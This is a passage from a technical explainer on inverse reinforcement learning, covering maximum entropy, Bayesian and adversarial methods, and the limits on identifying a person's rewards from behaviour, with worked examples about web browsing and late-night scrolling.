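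$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where ζ is a path, $f_\zeta$ is its feature counts, θ is the reward weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The same weights that match the counts also give the observed paths the highest probability. An algorithm can find them by repeatedly moving the weights along the gradient of the log-probability $\mathcal{L}$, which is the observed feature counts, $\tilde f$, minus the counts the model expects:

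$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta) f_\zeta$$

If the person opened more pages than the model predicts, the weight on opening pages goes up. When outcomes are certain, the problem has no local optima that fall short of the best fit, so small steps that improve the fit eventually reach it.

As a small example, we can treat the choice on the results list as a single step. The feature is 1 for opening a page and 0 for scrolling, and its weight is $w$. The model's probability of opening is then $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and the gradient per visit is 0.8 minus that probability. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 1.

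| Step | Weight | Predicted probability of opening | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.574 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.628 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.697 | 0.668 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 0.771 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 1.358 | 0.795 | 0.005 |

The weight converges to ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, where the predicted probability of opening is exactly 0.8. Because the model treats the choice as a single step, this weight represents the whole advantage of opening over scrolling, including the value of any reading that opening makes possible.

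The calculation also assumed that β is 1. For any β, the probability of opening is $1/(1+e^{-\beta w})$, and the fit requires only that $\beta w = 1.386$. If the observer assumes that the person is twice as rational, with β = 2, the inferred difference in reward halves to 0.693. At β = 10 it is 0.139. All three pairs of β and w give the same probability of opening, so the observer can't tell which is right by recording more clicks.

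Longer tasks have the same problem, because doubling every reward doubles every $Q^*$, and halving β cancels the change. In the causal entropy model, doubling α cancels it. Someone who opens pages 80 per cent of the time may care a lot about reading and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. To tell which of two people cares more about reading, an observer has to assume something about how carefully each of them chooses. Even with β fixed, many different reward functions can fit the behaviour equally well in a task of more than one step.

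In those longer tasks, the number of paths grows exponentially, so an algorithm can't list them all to compute the expected counts. Ziebart and colleagues use two passes instead. For each state, the first sums the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that could follow, working backwards from the end. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The second works forwards from the start to find how often each state is visited under the model, and those frequencies give the expected feature counts. Both passes use the transition probabilities.

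They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records and a road map with more than 300,000 segments. The reward depended on 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips not used in training, the model was given the start and end, and its most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 78.8 per cent of the distance. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and the Boltzmann-rational model gave 77.3 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and the choice between the two noisy models made little difference. However, the test relied on knowing each trip's destination, and the evening that ended in shipwrecks had none.

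The two models can disagree much more than this. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves at the first fork, and the other two share a road before they split. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model divides the probability at each fork, so the first route gets a half and the others get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw in the Boltzmann-rational model. When applied to browsing, however, their own model makes a page with fifty equally good links 25 times as attractive as a page with two. That is reasonable if the links lead to fifty different articles, but not if they all lead to the same one.

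A more serious difficulty arises when an action can have several outcomes. For these cases, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcomes. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 1, and another gives a reward of 10 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. The approximation predicts that the person will take the gamble 99 per cent of the time, because e¹⁰ is so large. Under maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart developed later, the person compares the expected rewards of 1 and 0.1, and gambles 29 per cent of the time.

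### Bayesian IRL

The methods so far return one reward function or one set of policies. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer, and that an algorithm should return a probability distribution over rewards. The observer starts with a prior distribution $P(R)$ and updates it on the demonstrations $D$:

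$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_i \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for the reward $R$. The peanut example was a calculation of this kind with only two candidate rewards.

A distribution for $w$ shows how strongly the data support an estimate. Suppose that every value of $w$ is equally likely beforehand and that β = 1. After ten visits to the results list with eight openings, the distribution has a mean of 1.59 and a standard deviation of 0.88, so the person might barely prefer opening. After 1,000 visits with 800 openings, the mean is 1.39 and the standard deviation is 0.08. But if β is really 2, $w$ should be 0.69, and the longer log has made the observer confident in the wrong value. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a given parameter. An observer could put a prior on β too, but the data would still provide information only about the product of β and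 $w$.

The prior can express what the observer expects a reward to look like. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the reward range when only a few states are goals. They also show that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's program finds the most probable reward under the first kind of prior, so its penalty λ was in effect an assumption about the person.

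Except in very small problems, the distribution has no convenient formula, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it:

1. Choose a random set of reward values on a fine grid, and compute the optimal policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid, which changes the rewards slightly.
3. Check whether the old policy is still optimal, and repair it if not.
4. Move to the new rewards with a probability that depends on how well they explain the demonstrations compared with the old ones.
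5. Repeat from step 2 many times. The rewards visited then approximate the distribution.

To choose its actions, an assistant can average the sampled rewards and follow the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss. They tested their method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that behaved reasonably well but not perfectly. It recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's method did.

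Planning takes the most computation, because each proposed reward requires new action values and a run may need thousands of proposals. The method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples action values first and then works out the reward that would produce them, which takes much less computation. It scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous states, such as a position or a speed.

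Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person isn't exploring and that their policy never changes. Both assumptions fail for someone who opens an article about a harbour to see whether harbours are interesting and then spends an hour on shipwrecks.

### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods train two models in turn. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out the general form. A discriminator $D$ receives demonstrations and outputs of the current policy, and learns to estimate the probability that each one is a demonstration. Its objective is

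$$\max_D \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r(x) = \log D(x) - \log(1 - D(x))$$

The discriminator then trains on the new outputs, and the cycle repeats until it can no longer tell the two apart.

On the results list, suppose the policy begins by opening pages half the time. The best possible discriminator then gives opening a reward of log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and scrolling a reward of log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The policy should open more often, but training is delicate because the policy should change only a little at a time. If it jumped to opening on almost every visit, the next discriminator would reward scrolling heavily and push it back toward scrolling.

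When the policy reaches 0.8, both rewards are log 1, which is zero. The policy now copies the person perfectly, but the discriminator gives no information about what the person wanted, because its reward measures only the remaining difference between the person and the policy.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known method of this type, accepts this because its aim is imitation. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues used in the experiment with the disabled ant, avoids it by building the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

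$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Now $D$ can equal one half everywhere only if $f$ equals the logarithm of the policy. For the results list, $f$ is therefore log 0.8 for opening and log 0.2 for scrolling. The difference is 1.386, which matches the maximum entropy fit and depends on β in the same way.

### When transitions are unknown, and when outputs are long texts

An observer who lacks a table of transition probabilities may still be able to test actions on a live website or in a simulator. That is enough for adversarial methods, which only need to run the policy and collect its outputs, and for feature matching if the reinforcement learning in step 4 learns by trial and error.

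The problem is harder with only a fixed log, because the log doesn't show what would have happened if the person had acted differently. Sun and van der Schaar note that a policy learned this way can't go far beyond the behaviour in the data. Copying the person's actions is always possible, but errors accumulate because one mistake leads to situations that the demonstrations never covered. In the worst case, doubling the length of the task quadruples the expected number of mistakes. That number only doubles if the policy can practise in the environment while an expert corrects it.

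| Method | What it needs to know or do | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Transition probabilities, or a simulator for the sampled version | No |
| Feature matching | Train and run new policies | With a language model as the policy, at high cost |
| Maximum entropy | Transition probabilities for the two-pass algorithm | Only with sampled texts |
| Bayesian IRL (PolicyWalk) | Transition probabilities | No |
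| Adversarial | Run the current policy | Yes |

Writing poses the opposite problem, because the transitions are completely known but there are too many states. Sun and van der Schaar describe the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state as the old text with the token added. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible texts of 150 tokens, about the length of a sonnet. That is too many for any algorithm that stores a value for each state.

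One option is to compare a text with a limited set of alternatives. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues considered only reasonably good routes between two places. Similarly, an observer could generate a hundred poems with a language model and fit a reward that makes the poet's own poem the most likely of the set. But the poet never considered those hundred poems, so this risks the same error as assuming that the shopper saw the cheaper peanuts.

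Asking people to choose between two texts avoids this, because the reader actually sees both. Developers of language models commonly train reward models on such comparisons using the one-step formula from the results list, which gives the probability of preferring the first text as $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. However, the resulting reward describes what readers prefer, and the poet may have wanted something else.

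Adversarial methods can use the finished poems directly. The discriminator gives each whole text one score, and the language model learns to write texts that score higher. Recent systems such as RARO and VARL develop this approach. Sun and van der Schaar show that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations and adversarial training minimise different measures of the distance between the model's texts and the demonstrations. Fine-tuning penalises the model for missing any kind of text in the demonstrations, so the model tends to cover all of them, whereas adversarial training penalises it for producing texts unlike the demonstrations, so it can do well by writing one kind of poem over and over.

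A single score for 150 tokens also provides little information about which line was at fault. And the discriminator can use any difference between the poets' work and the model's. If the poets use fewer dashes than the model, the discriminator can separate the two by counting dashes, and the model's next poems will have fewer dashes but be no better.

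## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

Many reward functions fit the observed behaviour even when the policy is known exactly and the behavioural model is correct. A reward function is identifiable if the data and the behavioural model together determine it, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it down to a set. This set, called the feasible reward set, contains every reward function consistent with the behaviour and the assumptions.

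Some reward functions that fit the observed behaviour are absurd. If the observer assumes optimal choice, a reward of 7 for every action in every state fits any log, since no action is then better than any other. Cao and colleagues point out that a function that rewards only the action the person took in each state can fit too. For someone browsing the web, that function would mean they valued making those exact clicks for their own sake.

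Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity about the reward function from ambiguity that matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states make an optimal agent behave the same way in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets of rewards differ only in scale and zero point, like Fahrenheit and Celsius, so nobody needs to know which is the true one.

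Two reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may get reward only from x, or also from a square y that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent heads for y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, then y also has value. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x.

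The noisy models remove some of this ambiguity. If the reward were constant, the person on the two-page site would open each page half the time, but in the log they open one page 80 per cent of the time. Doubling every reward would make the person choose the higher-reward page more often, so an observer who knows the entropy weight α can also infer the scale of the rewards. If α is unknown, observing the person in more environments doesn't help. Adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change the behaviour.

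### Potential shaping

A less obvious change to the reward also leaves behaviour alone. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

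On the two-page site, with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 0 for the list and 10 for the page. Opening a page then adds 9 to the reward, each choice to keep reading subtracts 1, and going back subtracts 10. For somebody who opens a page, reads for one step and goes back, the discounted total of these changes is 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. Somebody who opens a page and never leaves loses 1 at every later step, and those losses have a discounted total of 9, which cancels the initial gain. The changes total 0 on every path that starts from the list and −10 on every path that starts on the page, so they do not affect how paths with the same starting point compare.

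The original invented reward gave 1 for reading and 0 for everything else. After this adjustment, reading earns 0, opening earns 9, scrolling earns 0 and going back earns −10. On this site, a person with the new reward would behave identically to a person with the original one, even though the new numbers seem to describe someone who loves opening pages, doesn't care about reading them and hates leaving.

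### Every reward that fits a policy

For the causal entropy model, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward function that fits. If a person has policy π, and every action has some probability, then the rewards that produce π are exactly

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $T$ is the transition probability and α is the entropy weight, which Cao and colleagues write as λ. The function $v$ can assign any number to each state, and each choice of $v$ produces one reward function.

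The proof starts from a reward built with this formula. An action's total value is this reward plus the discounted value of the next state, using $v$ as the value function. The formula's last term cancels in this sum, leaving $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Dividing by α and taking exponentials gives $\pi(a \mid s)$ times a factor that is the same for every action in the state, so the model predicts π. Summing these exponentials over the actions, taking the logarithm and multiplying by α gives $v(s)$, so $v$ is the person's value function under this reward, including the entropy bonus. It is the only one because γ is below 1. Conversely, any reward that produces π has some value function, and rearranging the same equations puts that reward into the formula.

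The log therefore contains no direct information about $v$. Counting confirms this. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward function has $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state.

The two-page site has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers can be chosen freely. With α = 1 and $v(L) = 0$, we can try two very different values for the page.

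| Action | Probability in the log | Reward if $v(P) = 10$ | Reward if $v(P) = -10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| open a page | 0.8 | −9.223 | 8.777 |
| keep scrolling | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| keep reading | 0.6 | 0.489 | −1.511 |
| go back | 0.4 | 9.084 | −10.916 |

In the first column of rewards, the person dislikes opening a page but does it for the satisfaction of going back to the list later. In the second, they enjoy opening a page and dislike going back. Both columns give exactly the probabilities in the log, so no number of further clicks would favour either. The second column gives 18 more for opening, 2 less for each choice to keep reading and 20 less for going back, and after discounting, the later reductions cancel the gain from opening.

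Economists found the same limit in dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues, and stresses that it holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the rewards for actions the person never takes are also undetermined.

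An algorithm that returns a single reward has to choose a $v$, even if its designer didn't notice. If $v$ is the same everywhere, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the policy plus a constant, which is what adversarial IRL gave for the results list. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly make this choice, and that it amounts to assuming the person doesn't look ahead. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from those that fit. This gives the statistician a definite target to estimate, but the rule is a convention and provides no information about the person.

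The richer states that open-ended tasks need also have a drawback, because they add free numbers to the formula. Including the reading record for twenty pages raises the count from 20 to about 21 million.

### Assuming that only the state matters

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on the state. According to the *Lecture Note*, the policy then determines the reward up to a constant if only a constant potential changes the reward for all the actions in each state equally. The two-page site meets this condition because opening and scrolling lead to different places.

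No reward of this kind fits the log. If only the state mattered, the advantage of being on the page next over being on the list would be the same wherever the person was, so the odds of choosing the page would be equal in both states. Instead, they are 4 to 1 from the list and only 1.5 to 1 from the page. The assumption would have given a unique answer, but the person's behaviour violates it. The observer can discover this from the log, whereas a more flexible assumption might have fitted perfectly and still given the wrong answer.

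### Changing the website

Suppose the site starts opening links in a background tab. The person then stays on the list whether they open a page or scroll, so the choice depends only on the immediate rewards of the two actions. The first reward function in the table predicts that the person will open a page on about one in 2,000 visits to the list, while the second predicts that they will open one on all but about one in 32,000. A few visits are enough to rule out at least one of the two functions.

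Watching the new setting does more than choose between two candidates. From the formula, the difference between the two rewards on the list is

$$r(L,\text{open}) - r(L,\text{scroll}) = \ln 4 - 0.9\,\big(v(P) - v(L)\big)$$

and in the new setting this difference is the logarithm of the odds of opening. Suppose the person now opens pages half the time. The odds are 1 to 1, their logarithm is 0, and $v(P) - v(L)$ must be 1.54. Putting this into the formula, and adding a constant so that scrolling earns 0, gives 0 for opening, 1.25 for reading and 2.23 for going back. The person gets nothing from opening as such, and opens pages for what they can do afterwards. If they had kept opening on 80 per cent of visits, the difference in values would have been 0, and opening would have had an appeal of its own.

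Only the constant remains unknown. But the calculation assumes that opening a link is worth the same to the person in both settings. If part of the pleasure is seeing the page appear, a background tab removes that part and the inferred numbers are wrong.

The background tab works because it separates an action's immediate reward from what the action leads to later. Other changes can do the same. If the person stopped caring about the future (γ = 0), they would also choose between opening and scrolling by immediate reward alone. So would a person making the last click before a known deadline, if they didn't care which page they ended on. Cao and colleagues prove that a task with a fixed number of steps can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the person can reach enough different combinations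 of states. On the two-page site, two steps starting from the list would be enough.

### When two settings are enough

Cao and colleagues prove that two settings determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. Their condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. In each setting the value of every state is unknown, so with $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns. Every action in every state supplies one equation, which requires the action to earn the same reward in both settings. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

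$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

$T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two settings, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of linearly independent equations. It can't reach $2|S|$ because of the constant.

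For the two-page site before and after the background tabs, with γ = 0.9, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the matrix represent opening, scrolling, reading and going back, and its rank is 3, as required. If the site had stayed the same, the last two columns would repeat the first two and the rank would be 2, so a second log from an unchanged site adds no new information.

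When only the discount factor changes, the condition depends entirely on whether the actions lead to sufficiently different places. The two-page site also meets this condition. In a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered a simulated reward up to a constant, once by changing how often a move went astray and once by changing the discount factor.

Passing the test exactly guarantees little with real data. Suppose that, instead of always using a background tab, the new site fails to load the page on 1 per cent of clicks and leaves the person on the list. The rank is still 3, which passes the test. But if $v(P) - v(L)$ is 1, the probability of opening falls only from 80 per cent to about 79.94 per cent, and an observer would need roughly two million visits to detect the change reliably. With the background tab, the probability would fall to 62 per cent, and a few dozen visits would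 show it. Both papers warn about this sensitivity, and Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test for estimated transition probabilities.

Some tasks fail the test no matter how many settings the observer has. This happens when the state includes something that the person can't influence and that develops independently of everything else, such as the weather. A reward bonus for every rainy day wouldn't change the person's choices in any setting, so their behaviour can't reveal whether the bonus exists.

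Rolland and colleagues show that observers often don't need to identify the reward fully to predict behaviour in a new setting. They simulated agents moving on a grid under different patterns of wind. The agents' behaviour never fully determined the reward, and observing more than four agents did not narrow it further, but the recovered reward still produced the best policy under new winds. More generally, they show that observing two settings is enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if observing the third would not narrow the reward further.

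Restricting the reward to a few known features helps more. In a simulated firm with 400 states, two settings gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. When the observer knew the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two settings determined all three weights exactly.

Even when a reward is defined in terms of features, how much can be inferred about it from behaviour depends on the setting. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in one grid works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail when the agent changes grids. For example, if two features always occur together in one layout, an observer can't tell from behaviour there which of them the agent wanted.

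### Designing the experiments

An observer who can design the environments can learn much more quickly. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state, and an agent who always chooses optimally. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

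If the agent prefers staying in a state to an even gamble between the worst and best states, that state is worth more than halfway between them. The next gamble then offers a 75 per cent chance of the best state, and so on. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. An experimenter can test all the states at once, and the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

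For a real experimenter, who has fewer options, Amin and Singh propose choosing the next environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. They tested the approach on mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1. Even though the observer knew the agent's whole policy, the best result from any single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the least accurate square, which is more than half the largest reward.

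Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar result by varying payments. They split the reward into a part the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known part specific to the task, such as parking the car. An observer who can set the task-specific part can raise the payment for staying on a page until the person accepts, which reveals what the page was worth to them. Because the observer knows the size of the payments, this also fixes the scale of the reward.

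### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

The results so far assume a person who is optimal, or noisy in a known way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the observer knows, for each demonstrator, a limit ε on how far their expected total reward falls short of the best possible. The feasible set then contains every reward function under which each demonstrator is within their own limit.

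Suppose three articles have rewards that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Ann always picks A, Ben always picks B, and each pick has a reward within 0.1 of the highest. Ann's choice alone is compatible with A being worth 1 and the others nothing. Ben's choice rules that out, because his pick would then be 1 below the highest. Together, the two choices imply that A and B are within 0.1 of each other and that C is at most 0.1 above either. This inference doesn't require either person to choose optimally, or the observer to know who chooses better.

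Each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator does enough that no earlier one did and has a small enough limit. They also prove that the observer can get close to the rewards that suit an ideal demonstrator if some average of the demonstrators behaves almost like the ideal one, or if the demonstrators are all mediocre but their separate limits rule out every badly wrong reward.

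One test of the second case used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew one shortcut. Under the reward inferred by the new method, the truly best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. With maximum entropy IRL, the shortfall only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats frequent behaviour as desirable and nearly all the demonstrators walked past nearly every shortcut. A similar test with a language model had five demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool correctly. The new method ranked the correct answer above an almost correct one 75 per cent of the time with all five, while maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

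A constant reward still satisfies every limit. To rule it out, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline by the widest margin. If the baseline picks one of the three articles at random, this method assigns no reward to C and splits the total almost evenly between A and B. The inferred reward then depends on the baseline as well as on the demonstrators.

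Describing the whole feasible set is harder still. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that the number of observations of the demonstrator has to grow at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. An observer who hasn't seen what the person does in some state can't tell which rewards that choice would rule out. Writing even a sonnet-length poem involves far too many possible states for anyone to collect that many observations.

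One proposed method scores each reward function separately, by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under it. In the example given, a woman likes a muffin (1) slightly more than a cake (0.99) and dislikes soup (−1), so she always eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake scores 0.01, which is nearly perfect, while one that gives soup 1 and the other two −1 scores 2. Both scores are reasonable, but a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for soup also scores 0.01, even though it ranks the soup she dislikes highest. Because she only ever eats muffins, the observer has no evidence of how she compares cake with soup.

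### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer may not need to know which of the remaining rewards is true. Skalse and Abate give a test for this. Let $f(R)$ be the behaviour that a reward function $R$ produces, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the observer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy for an assistant. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \ \text{ implies } \ g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

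for every pair of reward functions. In other words, any two rewards that the data can't separate must give the same answer.

The two strange reward functions for the website pass this test if the assistant works on the original site. Under both, the policy with the highest total reward is to open a page and read for ever, which earns −4.82 starting from the list. Skalse and Abate prove that, with the two noisy models, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. With the optimal model, the rewards that fit agree on the best policies but usually not on the order of the others, so an assistant that can't manage the best policy may choose badly among the rest.

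The same two rewards fail when links open in background tabs, because an assistant that starts on the list would scroll forever under the first reward and open links forever under the second.

Transferring an inferred reward to a new setting is harder when the reward depends on what an action leads to. Suppose a link leads to an article 90 per cent of the time and to an error page otherwise. Behaviour depends only on the average reward for following the link, so the separate rewards for the article and the error page can't be inferred from it. Both would be needed to work out the new average if the error rate changed.

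| Reward for the article | Reward for the error page | Average with 10% errors | Average with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −80 | 1 | 5.5 |
| −10 | 100 | 1 | −4.5 |

The first row describes someone who wants articles, and the second describes someone who collects error pages. They follow the link equally often until an engineer fixes half the errors. Making the reward depend only on the state and action, as Cao and Rolland do, doesn't solve the problem, because the reward of 1 for following the link would be an average over the old outcomes and would be wrong once they change.

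Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three standard models of behaviour, some rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well have different best policies after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because potential shaping depends on that factor.

These are worst cases. Few observers would seriously consider that someone might like error pages, and a Bayesian with a sensible prior would give that explanation almost no weight. But that judgement comes from general knowledge of people, not from the log. Such knowledge helps less with an open-ended task, where the person may have most enjoyed what looks like a wrong turn.

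### What an open-ended task can supply

Changing the setting is the most practical of these remedies for web browsing. People use the same sites on phones and laptops, and companies often test two layouts on different visitors. Amin and Singh mention a marketer watching website users as a possible application. An assistant can also change the setting just by reordering the results. The learner in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly learns an agent's reward by watching it in different environments that the learner creates.

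Comparing behaviour across settings requires the reward to be the same in each one. Suppose someone browsing pages about shipwrecks wants to read about a harbour at one point in the evening and to find a hotel at another. An observer who changed the layout at nine o'clock, between the two, would be comparing behaviour with different goals. Showing each layout to a separate group of visitors at the same time avoids the delay, but the observer then has to assume that both groups want the same things. Assuming the same reward is more reasonable for a small, frequent choice, such as whether to open a link now or save it for later, than for a whole evening of browsing.

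Discount factors are less useful. Someone with a train to catch probably looks less far ahead, but the theorem requires both values of γ, and neither is known. A deadline is easier to observe than γ, but it may also change what the person is trying to do, which would invalidate the comparison.

The rank condition requires a full list of states and their transition probabilities. An observer can write these down for a site with a few kinds of page. With the reading records included, the matrix has about 42 million columns, and most of its entries describe situations nobody has ever been in. Features would make the calculation manageable, but the observer would have to know in advance everything the person might care about.

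The halving experiments require the person to return repeatedly to the same state. If the first of ten questions about a harbour article makes the person read it, they have already read it when they answer the other nine. Similarly, a poet can't write the same poem ten times under different conditions, because the second attempt starts with knowledge of the first.

Limits on suboptimality are hard to set for writing, even though they would allow for imperfect demonstrators. Someone can say that a poem falls short of the best by at most 0.1 only if they know what the best poem would be worth. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the system's performance on separate data, but an open-ended task has no agreed measure of performance to check.

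An assistant that can't identify the reward may still be able to limit its mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove this for an agent that can't choose its tasks and gets a demonstration after each mistake. If the tasks repeat, the agent may never learn the whole reward, but it can keep doing what worked before. With ten features, each with a weight between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent makes at most about 1,065 mistakes over any sequence of tasks. That is the worst case, and many users would give up much sooner. The guarantee also requires the user to recognise each mistake and know what the best behaviour would have been, which is hard for someone who only discovers what they wanted as they go.

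## When the person's errors and habits are unknown

Someone who meant to go to bed at midnight is still scrolling through videos at 12:30. They may be enjoying the videos, they may want to sleep but lack the self-control to stop, or they may be scrolling out of habit without caring much either way. The methods described so far start from a model of the person's behaviour, and the choice of model largely determines which explanation the observer reaches.

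Suppose the person carries on scrolling on 80 per cent of nights. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | How the person chooses | Reward for scrolling, compared with bed |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 1.39 |
| Weak self-control | The same, but gives the next day's tiredness a fifth of its proper weight | 2 for the videos and −3.07 for the tiredness, or −1.07 in all |
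| Habit | Carries on 80% of the time, whatever the rewards are | Could be anything |
| Reversed | Prefers worse options, β = −1 | −1.39 |

Recording more nights won't distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict 80 per cent. But an assistant should queue another video for the first person and offer to close the app for the second.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the person's skill, biases and habits:

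$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to infer both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three especially empty explanations, which they call degenerate:

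- the planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere;
- the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Every explanation also has a reversed version. If $-p$ is the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$, then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$, because the two minus signs cancel. So a person who skilfully pursues their goals behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and skilfully works against them.

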